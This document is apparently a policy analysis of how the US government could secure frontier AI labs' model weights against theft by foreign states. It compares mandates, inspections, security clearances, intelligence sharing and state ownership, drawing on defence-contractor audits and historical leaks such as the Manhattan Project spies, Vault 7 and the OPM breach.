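Since 2017, Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to follow a NIST security standard, which includes requirements for staff training and two-factor login. For eight years the government mostly relied on these contractors to report their own compliance rather than having it independently checked, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

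The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) began with a sample of 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out because, for example, their contracts had expired or they kept the information on government networks. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine of the remaining contractors, including weak passwords, missing multifactor login and known flaws that nobody had fixed.

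The sample was small and the auditors did not choose it at random, so it cannot be used to estimate an industry-wide failure rate. But CSIS reports that a 2022 review of 10 research contractors found every one in violation. Contractors failed all 19 checks across the two samples, which would be very surprising if most contractors were complying.

The 2019 audit also criticized the government. Contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before giving it a contract, and they did not always know which contractors held sensitive information. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency acted promptly. The same department could end up running a nationalized lab, which would also need outside auditors.

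The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and finalized in a simpler form in 2024. From November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves to qualify for new contracts. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, usually valid for three years. Government assessors would have begun checking the highest-priority programmes a year later.

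On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its move to outside assessors. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments would continue. Nine years after the duty began, most contractors were still checking themselves, apart from occasional government inspections.

The department's main reason was the cost to small businesses. It had estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total as high as $594,000. As CSIS points out, that figure includes protections the companies should have had since 2017, so critics were partly blaming the inspection for the cost of obeying the existing rule.

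There were also too few assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed the certificate, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, and by late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organizations with 633 certified assessors. To certify every contractor every three years, each organization would have to complete about 290 assessments a year. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, urged the Defense Department to address such external obstacles.

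The Pentagon also could not be sure that the assessors were competent. A 2025 audit found that it had not properly followed its own procedures for checking assessors' eligibility before approving them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026).

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted a programme that relied less on assessments at a single moment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms.

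Most of these problems would be much smaller for frontier labs. A $102,000 assessment is a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue, and five labs do not need hundreds of assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that at this scale government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Independence matters because a lab that chooses and pays its own assessor can switch to another after a bad report.

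The pause still shows how enforcement of a lab standard could fail. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build its AI security framework into this same certification programme, so delays to the programme could affect the labs directly. The officials who suspended the outside checks cited a "strategic imperative to reduce bureaucracy" and wanted to buy technology faster. A government eager to deploy AI quickly could drop lab inspections for the same reasons. Any estimate of p(m), the risk of theft under a mandate, has to include the chance that officials stop enforcing the mandate.

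### Health care, chemicals, electricity and nuclear power

Self-certification had similar results among American health-care providers under HIPAA, the law that protects patient records. In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services mostly relied on organizations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked even basic protections for electronic records.

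The department has never had enough staff to inspect everyone. The law covers more than a million organizations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were 60, or about one for every 17,000 organizations. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that its audits were too narrow to show whether providers protected electronic records well.

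The programme for chemical sites was closer to SAFE-AI. It covered only high-risk sites, and federal officials reviewed each site's security plan and worked with managers to improve it. It also screened workers and visitors against a terrorist watchlist and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But a 2020 audit found that officials had not reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, which would be far too slow for AI.

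In 2023 the chemical programme's legal authority expired and CISA, which ran it, lost the power to enforce its rules. They were still unenforceable when Mitch and colleagues published in 2025. Congress could avoid this for AI labs by passing a mandate with no expiry date. The risk of a lapse modestly favours state ownership, since a government that owned a lab would not lose control of it because a law had expired, although Congress could still cut the lab's budget.

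Power companies show why a voluntary standard may not be enough. For years their industry body set voluntary standards for keeping the grid reliable and secure, and some companies did not fully follow them. The body asked for stronger powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. A 2019 review still found that the industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recommended practice.

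Nuclear regulation gives the government the strongest position. A company cannot run a reactor without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can change, suspend or revoke. Operators must report events that could compromise security. The commission inspects plants with repeated or serious problems more closely and publishes its enforcement actions. Mitch and colleagues give no figures on how often plants fail security inspections or how they would fare against a foreign state, so their account is better evidence of strong legal powers than of good results.

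A similar licence for frontier training would require a lab to prove that it was ready before it created something worth stealing. However, a slow regulator would hold up the country's best labs. A deadline after which a lab may proceed without an answer would solve that problem, but the rule would then be only as strong as the agency's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed AI framework for letting developers release a model if government testers had not finished in time. When the federal programme that approves cloud services fell behind, some government departments got tired of waiting and used services that it had not approved.

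These cases support mandates much more strongly than self-certification. Independent auditors found serious gaps at defence contractors and health-care providers that had certified their own compliance. A lab should not be able to meet a security duty by self-certifying, and government inspectors should check the security of the most valuable models. None of the cases shows that a well-inspected private company can keep out a top intelligence service, because hardly any of the rules were designed for that.

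### Can an inspection show that a lab is secure?

A lab could pass every inspection and still have its model weights stolen, because inspectors check for required protections and a top intelligence service looks for flaws the defenders don't know about. Certification can also miss known flaws. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card businesses and found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

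A penetration test is more realistic than a checklist, but it cannot prove that a lab is safe either. Suppose that a top service would have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the model in any one attempt, and that the government's testers are equally good. They would fail nine times out of ten, so one failed attempt tells the regulator very little. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent when *n* is 29:

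0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The regulator would need to see 29 failed attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that each attempt had less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. That 10 per cent threshold is roughly the standard Aschenbrenner's expert had in mind when talking about single digits. CISA once spent eight months on a realistic test of a single federal agency, and 29 tests of that length would take more than 19 years if they ran one after another. The lab's defences would also have to stay the same throughout. A test team is also unlikely to have the $1 billion and 1,000 people that the SL5 draft assumes the attacker has.

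The best reply is that the same reasoning applies to a government lab. Nobody could prove that a state-owned project was safe from Chinese intelligence, and its managers would have their own checklists. Without proof, both p(m) and p(s), the risk under state ownership, are uncertain, but this does not show that p(s) is lower. Anyone who favours a takeover on these grounds would have to explain why the state would find and fix flaws more reliably in its own lab than in a company it inspects.

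A regulator may find it harder than a state owner to detect security flaws, because a company can hide things from an inspector and has a commercial reason to do so. A state owner can look without asking permission. Regulators can narrow this difference with resident inspectors, a legal right to enter without notice and protection for whistleblowers. They could also punish a lab much more severely for concealing a flaw than for having one. State agencies hide embarrassing failures too, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

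Tests are also far better at showing that a lab is insecure than at proving it is secure. One successful break-in is enough to show how an attacker could get in. If the regulator then forces the lab to fix the flaw and sends the testers back, the risk of theft falls, even though nobody can measure that risk exactly. This works best when the testers choose their own targets and arrive unannounced, because a lab that knows what they will examine has a reason to spend its money there.

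An SL5 mandate would be harder to inspect than SAFE-AI because the inspector would need to know how the best foreign intelligence services break in. Much of that knowledge is classified, so the regulator would depend on how much the government's own intelligence agencies were willing to share.

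## What can a government give a private lab without owning it?

Supporters of nationalization tend to reserve six powers for the state: holding secret knowledge of how foreign spies break in, investigating staff, imprisoning leakers, testing defences with expert attackers, guarding sites with armed force, and hunting spies. Private companies in the United States already benefit from all six in some form, but frontier labs face obstacles to most of them.

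| Power | Companies that already benefit | Main obstacle for a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and clearing staff | Defence contractors | A clearance requires classified work and a government sponsor |
| Prison for leaks | Any company with trade secrets; harsher laws protect classified work | A lab's weights are not classified by default |
| Secret intelligence about attackers | Defence contractors, Google, Microsoft | Newer labs may lack cleared staff and secure rooms |
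| Expert attack teams | Defence contractors and critical infrastructure | Too few testers, and the lab has to agree |
| Armed protection | Nuclear power plants | No equivalent rules for AI sites |
| Hunting spies | Any company that a foreign service targets | Investigators may not hear about a suspicious event |

### How defence contractors hold government secrets

Private companies design most American weapons, so they hold a great deal of classified information. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) sets the rules for protecting it. The programme began with an executive order in 1993, according to its advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of the vetting and inspection.

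Suppose the Air Force hires a company to develop a secret radar. The Air Force first sponsors the company for a facility clearance, which permits a business to handle classified information. DCSA examines who owns the company and vets its senior managers. If foreign investors could influence the business, it has to limit their power, for instance by putting cleared American directors in charge of the secret work. Engineers who need access to the secrets then apply for personal clearances. The company also has to appoint a security officer, allow DCSA inspections and run a programme to detect insider threats. In May, DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) gave contractors new guidance on these programmes.

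The government keeps checking people after it clears them. In May, DCSA (2026) announced that contractor staff would no longer need periodic reinvestigations, because continuous vetting now searches criminal, financial and terrorism records for new problems. Continuous vetting covers about 984,000 people in industry, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs.

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 security violations and over 1,000 unfixed vulnerabilities at contractors' sites. A violation does not mean that a spy obtained anything, but clearing a company evidently does not make it secure. The government also already inspects private firms on a far larger scale than five frontier labs would require.

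Foreign ownership rules could cause difficulty for labs with international investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), and a listed company has less control over who buys its shares. DCSA aims to finish most vetting of facilities and foreign ownership within 14 days, but that target is a poor guide to how long a complicated company would wait today.

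As a substitute for nationalization, the NISP has the same two gaps as section 1513. It protects only a company's classified work, so a lab could keep its best commercial model on an ordinary network. A company can also leave the programme by giving up its classified work.

### How long a clearance takes

The official figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026. The council oversees vetting across the federal government. ClearanceJobs separately reported DCSA's figures for contractor staff, whose position tends to be closer to that of lab employees.

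| What the figure measures | Top Secret and other high-risk posts | Secret and other moderate-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process across government, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| The government's target for the whole process | 75 days | 40 days |
| Investigation alone, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| Whole process for contractor staff, all cases | 243 days | 197 days |

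The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest cases. More than half of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance come after the investigation, while officials evaluate the results. All these figures should be treated with some caution because GAO has warned that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight.

For high-risk posts, the government-wide wait fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026. A DCSA official credited AI with cutting some background checks from months to hours, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. But the council's *Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* put DCSA's pending investigations at over 152,000 by the spring quarter, up from 98,000 in January, so the improvement may not last.

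A lab that applied for Top Secret clearances on the day it decided to move to SL5 would wait about eight months on average, so it would miss the SL5 Task Force's six-month target even if everything else were ready. To meet the target, it would have to get its key staff cleared in advance, just as it would have to order chips and put up buildings early.

About 80 per cent of people who go through federal vetting, according to incomplete data, can start work after a preliminary check. For high-risk posts this took an average of 24 days in the spring. Starting before the investigation finishes might be acceptable for an engineer who works far from the weights, but a spy could do a lot of damage if the lab gave full access that early.

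The government could process security clearances for lab staff first. If five labs each needed clearances for 500 people (a hypothetical figure), the 2,500 cases would add less than 2 per cent to DCSA's pending investigations. State ownership alone would not shorten the wait, because researchers who became federal employees would need the same investigations. Slow vetting is therefore a reason to expect a higher risk of theft at first, whether the government mandates security standards or takes over the labs.

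### Why a lab's own weights fall outside the system

According to RAND, a person can get a clearance only if they need classified information for official duties and a government agency sponsors them. An engineer who looks after a lab's most valuable weights meets neither condition, because the weights are a company's trade secret. The lab also cannot classify the weights as Top Secret itself, because Executive Order 13526 (2009) limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it.

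A classified contract only partly solves this problem. Some employees would get clearances for the government's project, but colleagues who trained the lab's commercial model might never have undergone a government background investigation.

The federal government also vets some people who have no access to classified information. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, which accompanies the council's progress report, says that the government vets people for posts that could materially affect national security "with or without access to classified information". This applies to people who work for the government, including its contractors, and Congress could extend the idea to people who handle frontier models.

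### Three ways round the obstacle

#### Classified contracts

The quickest route is for an agency to pay a lab to do classified work on its frontier model. The government could then sponsor clearances and classify weights the lab produced for it, without any new law. But the lab can refuse the contract. The arrangement is also awkward for a model the lab wants to sell, because a company can't put a classified model on the public internet. It works much better for a version made for the armed forces or a model the lab keeps for its own research.

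Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government might grant security clearances to lab employees whose work is in the national interest, even if the lab has no federal contract. But only US citizens are eligible for clearances, and many of the labs' best researchers are foreign nationals.

#### A vetting law

Congress could instead require background checks for everyone with access to the most capable models, whatever the legal status of the weights. Under one option Mitch and colleagues describe, DCSA would carry out parts of the usual investigation, such as checking for links to foreign intelligence services, and give the findings to the lab. The lab would decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. This could cover foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures.

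A simpler option is for the lab to submit names to the government and receive a pass or fail for each. The government already screens port workers for criminal records and links to terrorism. The lab would learn much less this way, but it would also see less of people's private information.

Any such law would have to deal with employment rules, such as California's ban on employers asking about criminal history on a first job application. The Institute for Progress points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for exceptions. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argued that checks based on individual risk would let labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers.

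Government databases are still a limited defence. They can flag an innocent person because of an old or incomplete record, and they may miss an employee who becomes willing to sell secrets after running into debt. A competent spy service will also try to recruit people with no suspicious history.

#### Making AI information secret by law

Congress has already made some privately produced information secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design data are "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone creates them, even someone who has never worked for the government. Congress adopted this rule in 1946 together with a state monopoly over nuclear energy. In 1954 it opened civilian nuclear power to private companies but kept the secrecy rule, so the rule can exist without the monopoly.

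In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) proposes something similar for AI. A new classification system would treat the highest-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and clearances, and the government would audit the data centres. Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, thinks a full programme like the Manhattan Project might not be necessary.

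AI is much harder to divide into secret and public parts than nuclear physics. Few people outside a weapons programme need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but engineers at thousands of companies use the basic methods behind frontier models. A law could set the boundary by what a model can do, but a model that a lab had discussed openly for months might then become a state secret after one alarming test result.

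The higher courts have also never settled how far the Constitution lets a born-secret law restrict private speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before they could rule because others had published similar information.

The NSA is considering clearances for AI research on codebreaking, which would be a small step in this direction. It may also limit how far commercial customers can use AI to probe encryption for flaws. Constantin, citing Reuters, notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The agency has sent the proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

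A vetting law seems the best way to protect weights. It would apply to the people who can access them and leave the rest of the lab's work public. A born-secret law would allow heavier penalties but cause far more disruption. Contracts could require vetting while Congress writes the law.

### A private imitation of the clearance system

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a version of clearances that labs could run themselves. It divides a lab's jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close each job is to the protected models.

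| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and audits of accounts | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring than SenL-2 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Duty to report travel; two-person approval for critical work |
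| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring; new checks every 13 months | Special handling rules; restrictions after leaving the lab |

The draft's two-person rule for operations on the weights makes up for some of the weakness in the vetting. Suppose that each custodian has an independent 1 per cent chance of working for a foreign service. In a team of 50, the chance that at least one does is

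1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

but the chance that any given pair both do is only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

These numbers are invented, and the second is too optimistic if a spy can choose a partner or help a friend get hired. The rule also doesn't protect secrets that one person can remember.

Employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's security clearance form. The lab could check the answers only against sources that a company can lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while someone who lies to a private employer may lose only their job.

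Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". If it falls short of SL5, they suggest that labs seek help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to this work, so the admission deserves some weight. The admission supports the claim that a lab needs the state for vetting, but all three remedies leave the lab in private hands.

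Labs have also been hiring former government employees. Constantin, relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years had led its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic had hired from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. These hires bring experience, but they can no longer get a warrant or search a classified database. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs. A quick government check of passport and visa records might help a lot in such cases.

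### Sharing secret intelligence

Intelligence agencies can warn a lab that a foreign service is targeting it and explain how that service operates. Mitch and colleagues divide this information into three kinds. Strategic intelligence covers which states want the lab's models and how badly, so that executives can decide how much to spend on security. Operational intelligence describes a particular campaign and its methods. Tactical intelligence includes details such as the internet addresses an attacker is using, which a security team can block immediately.

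A person in industry told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too much tactical data, which companies can often find for themselves, and too little information that would help executives make decisions. Others complained that warnings were hard to act on, or that they did not know which of many agencies to talk to. In a 2019 survey of security staff whose organizations used threat intelligence, fewer than one in five named a government programme as their main source.

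An agency can share secrets with a lab by clearing some of the lab's staff and briefing them in a SCIF, a secure facility for classified information. It can also write a "tearline", a short version with the sources and methods removed. Cleared staff learn more from a briefing than they would from a tearline, but they cannot pass it on to most of the colleagues who would have to act on it. If the agency learned that spies were sending fake job offers to AI researchers, for example, it could use a tearline to give every lab a list of the email addresses involved. Each lab would search its records and report back, even if it found nothing. A lead agency would combine the reports and send the affected labs more detail.

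A government can share classified information with a lab it doesn't own. Google and Microsoft already take part in such sharing, while newer labs may first need to build secure rooms and get staff cleared. Officials might still withhold their most sensitive sources from a private company, especially one with foreign staff and investors. A state-owned lab would have better access, although intelligence agencies also keep secrets from other parts of government.

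### Borrowing the government's hackers

The government's best security testing teams use classified reports to imitate Chinese or Russian operations. They are also more patient than most commercial testers, whose engagements typically last two or three months. NSA teams can test defence contractors, and CISA offers free tests to some private organizations.

The Institute for Progress would go much further. It proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA lead test attacks on the most important AI systems every three months. The teams would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and see what a rogue employee could do with a real login. Labs would have to fix serious flaws quickly.

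Test attacks on a lab by government teams are probably the most useful thing the state could add to an inspection regime, but experts are scarce. Government test teams have trouble keeping staff, the armed forces already want more of their time than they have, and CISA lost some of its testers to spending cuts in early 2025. Mitch and colleagues also expect labs to worry about exposing trade secrets or inviting new regulation. They suggest beginning with joint exercises, in which the attackers explain what they are doing while the lab's defenders watch. A mandate could later require the lab to accept surprise test attacks, but Congress would have to pay for the people to carry them out.

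### Prison, armed guards and spy-hunting

American law already punishes people who steal from private labs, but Linwei Ding was sentenced to only less than a year for taking Google's trade secrets. The Espionage Act allows far heavier sentences, including life imprisonment or death in some cases of passing defence information to a foreign government. Prosecutors normally use it to protect classified material, and it is uncertain whether it would cover a company's own model weights. A classified contract would remove most of that uncertainty, because the act applies to contractors' staff as well as civil servants.

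Private companies can have armed protection too. The operators of American nuclear power plants employ armed guards, and federal rules specify the kinds of attack they must prepare for. But those rules do not require special protection against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments; that remains the state's responsibility. An SL5 mandate would go further by requiring AI companies to defend against foreign states.

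Armed force matters more against sabotage than against theft, because an intelligence service trying to copy a file secretly has good reason to avoid violence. If a data centre needed military protection, the government could provide it by agreement with the owner. The Institute for Progress proposes giving the Pentagon a role in the physical security of SL5 sites, but its proposal covers government-owned sites.

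The government can help protect a lab from spies whether or not it owns the lab. The FBI can get warrants, follow suspects and run double agents, while other agencies try to disrupt foreign intelligence services abroad. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China every 12 hours. Arnold complains that such work too often catches spies after they have got in.

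Investigators could act earlier if labs reported suspicious events. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in to its staff forum. In October 2026 the company was involved in another case, an alleged attempt to record a meeting. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who said AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access. A duty to report within 72 hours, like the one in Senator Gillibrand's bill, would give the FBI a better chance of connecting events at several labs.

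### What agencies have offered the labs so far

Before 2026, most of the available help came from programmes for other industries. The NSA's AI Security Center offered defence contractors threat intelligence, penetration tests and advice on using AI securely, so a lab with Pentagon work could benefit. CISA held practice exercises with AI companies and, in January 2025, published a guide to sharing information. The FBI shared warnings with infrastructure companies through its InfraGard network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models, which is separate from protecting them against spies.

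The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan called for better sharing of government intelligence, more effort by the intelligence agencies to identify AI risks, and a centre where AI companies could exchange warnings. An intelligence bill from the same year would instruct the Director of National Intelligence to work with AI developers, according to ClearanceJobs.

The administration's secret safety work with companies and the NSA's help in defending labs show that agencies are willing to protect companies the government does not own. But the public has few details about this work, and a voluntary arrangement can end if either side loses interest. In August 2026 lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker. A mandate could require both the labs and the government to take part, put a named agency in charge, and fund the work.

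### Powers that remain with an owner

The government can use each of the six powers on behalf of a private lab. The main advantage of owning the lab is that the government could use them without a new law or the company's consent.

A government that owned the weights could classify them immediately. It could also inspect the lab and give orders more freely than a regulator could. But its power would still be limited, because government employees keep some constitutional protection against searches and some rights against dismissal.

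A government that owned a lab could also choose not to sell access to a model. That might be the safest course for a very dangerous model, but the directors of a listed company would find it hard to justify to their shareholders. A law could forbid the sale, but if the ban wiped out most of the company's value, its investors would probably demand compensation. The government might then pay a large part of what a takeover would have cost.

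A government can't force researchers to stay, whether it owns the lab or only regulates it. Researchers who dislike the vetting, the windowless rooms or the new employer can resign from a government lab as easily as from a private one.

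## Have state-run programmes kept secrets better than regulated contractors?

The security case for a takeover assumes that a government would have the legal power to guard a lab and would do it well. An expert cited by Aschenbrenner put the risk of theft from a government project below 10%. Yet Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government among the things foreign intelligence services have already achieved.

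Six well-known American cases give some idea of how state programmes and private contractors have done.

| Stolen material | Owner of the site | Who took it or let it out | Time before discovery | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb designs, from 1944 | US government | Klaus Fuchs, of the British mission; David Greenglass, a US Army machinist; Theodore Hall, a physicist at the laboratory | About five years or more | Vetting and surveillance of staff |
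| NSA hacking tools, published from 2016 | Unclear, perhaps a remote computer outside the agency | An NSA employee or contractor, on the investigators' main theory | About three years until publication | Someone left the tools exposed |
| Federal clearance files, 2014–15 | US government | Hackers using a contractor's login | 11 months | No two-factor login |
| CIA hacking tools ("Vault 7"), 2016 | CIA | Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer | 11 months | Monitoring, passwords and internal barriers |
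| Designs of the C-17 transport aircraft, around 2010 | Boeing | Chinese military hackers, with help from a businessman | About three years | Probably defences against hostile email, and monitoring |
| Data on the F-35 fighter, around 2010 | Private contractors | Outside hackers | Not public | Protection of unclassified files |

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for what Aschenbrenner proposed, because it was a secret state programme that a rival state badly wanted to penetrate. It kept the bomb hidden from Germany and Japan, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history. Soviet intelligence learned much more. Fuchs passed on detailed weapon designs from Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the bomb. Hall supplied information on implosion, in which explosives crush a bomb's core to set it off. Greenglass, who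 worked on implosion parts, sent what he knew through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

The three men were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew that the others were spying. Historians did not confirm until 2019 that a fourth man, Oscar Seborer, had also spied there during the war (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*).

The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence officers caught Soviet contacts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. In 1944 the project's internal history claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, but Klaus Fuchs had been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union since about the end of 1941. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes the page of the history that made this claim,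 which the Energy Department had overlooked and declassified only in 2014.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs by reading Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950. The same messages pointed to Hall, who the Nuclear Museum says had continued passing information about the hydrogen bomb after the war. Hall refused to admit anything, and the government did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court, so prosecutors never charged him. The state therefore had to give up one advantage, the threat of prison, to protect another, its secret knowledge of foreign spies.

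OSTI estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was almost identical to the one the United States had tested four years earlier. Stolen AI weights could help a thief much sooner, because even with the drawings, Soviet engineers still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of four earlier technologies, Vermeer (2024) found that information is far harder to control than physical things.

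Most of the atomic spies of the 1940s volunteered because they believed in communism, and OSTI thinks there were so many sympathizers that some penetration was almost unavoidable. China probably has fewer ideological volunteers in American AI labs, but it can pay people to spy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China* reports that a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a sailor, of espionage in August 2025. Prosecutors said he had sold defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000.

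### The CIA's stolen tools

Schulte worked in the CIA unit that builds hacking tools. His managers had some warning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*. They moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague. In April he restored his own administrator rights over a project he had left. The managers noticed, warned him and ordered that all developers lose such rights.

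But Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his access, copy the unit's entire archive from the backups and delete hundreds of log files. He then sent the archive to WikiLeaks, which began releasing it in March 2017.

The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. The agency's own *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users had shared administrator passwords and that most of the sensitive tools had no barriers between them. The unit had no effective controls on removable storage devices and did not monitor its users' activity. As a result, the CIA could estimate only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A model with one trillion one-byte parameters takes up one terabyte, so the estimate ranges from about a fifth of that model's size to 34 times its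 size.

This network had passed its certification and met every CIA requirement then in force. The inquiry blamed a culture in which the unit built new cyberweapons "at the expense of securing their own systems". The unit had no shareholders and sold nothing, so removing commercial pressure from a lab might not remove the temptation to put speed ahead of security. The CIA had also let the people in charge of such networks decide how far to police themselves, which in effect made security voluntary in part of a state agency.

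The inquiry judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks had not obtained one folder on the network, which held the final versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to steal. The SL5 draft relies on the same two obstacles, restricted access and a file too large to move quickly, and a private lab can use both.

The inquiry also admitted that if Schulte had quietly given the files to a foreign state, the CIA might "still be unaware of the loss".

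### The NSA's published tools

The labs would depend heavily on the NSA for advice about foreign spies, so the NSA's own losses matter. Between August 2016 and April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which criminals and foreign states could then use. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) notes that some of the tools went into the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, each of which caused billions of dollars in damage.

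Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. The leading theory in September 2016 was that an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left them on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016) reported that the person had admitted the error soon afterwards. The NSA did not warn the companies whose products the tools could break into. It set its sensors to look for anyone using the tools against American or allied targets, and found nothing.

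Investigators also examined Harold Martin, a contractor the FBI had arrested for taking government material home. They found some clues linking his computers to the tools but no conclusive evidence, according to a news report quoted by the security site OODA Loop. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in a guide to cyber law, still treats the origin of the files as uncertain.

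Symantec's *Buckeye* later found that another group had used a version of one NSA tool in March 2016, five months before the first release. The group, which Axios links to China, attacked targets in Hong Kong and Belgium. Symantec thought the hackers might have rebuilt the tool from network traffic they captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, and the hackers did not need to break into the agency. A government that deployed its own AI model widely would run a similar risk.

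The Shadow Brokers case also shows how much the public depends on the thief's choices to learn of a theft. Schneier (2017) noted in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* that whoever stole the files in 2013 kept quiet for three years. He guessed that Russia then published them to warn the Obama administration.

### The government's files on its own staff

Hackers broke into the network of the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for most federal agencies. They took files on more than 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Many observers attributed the attack to China.

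According to the timeline in Krebs on Security (2016), the government's cyber emergency team told OPM in March 2014 that someone was taking data from its network. OPM watched the hacker for two months and expelled them on 27 May. But a second hacker had logged in on 7 May with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. This hacker stayed in the network and took the clearance files that summer and the fingerprints the following spring. OPM did not detect the second hacker until 15 April 2015.

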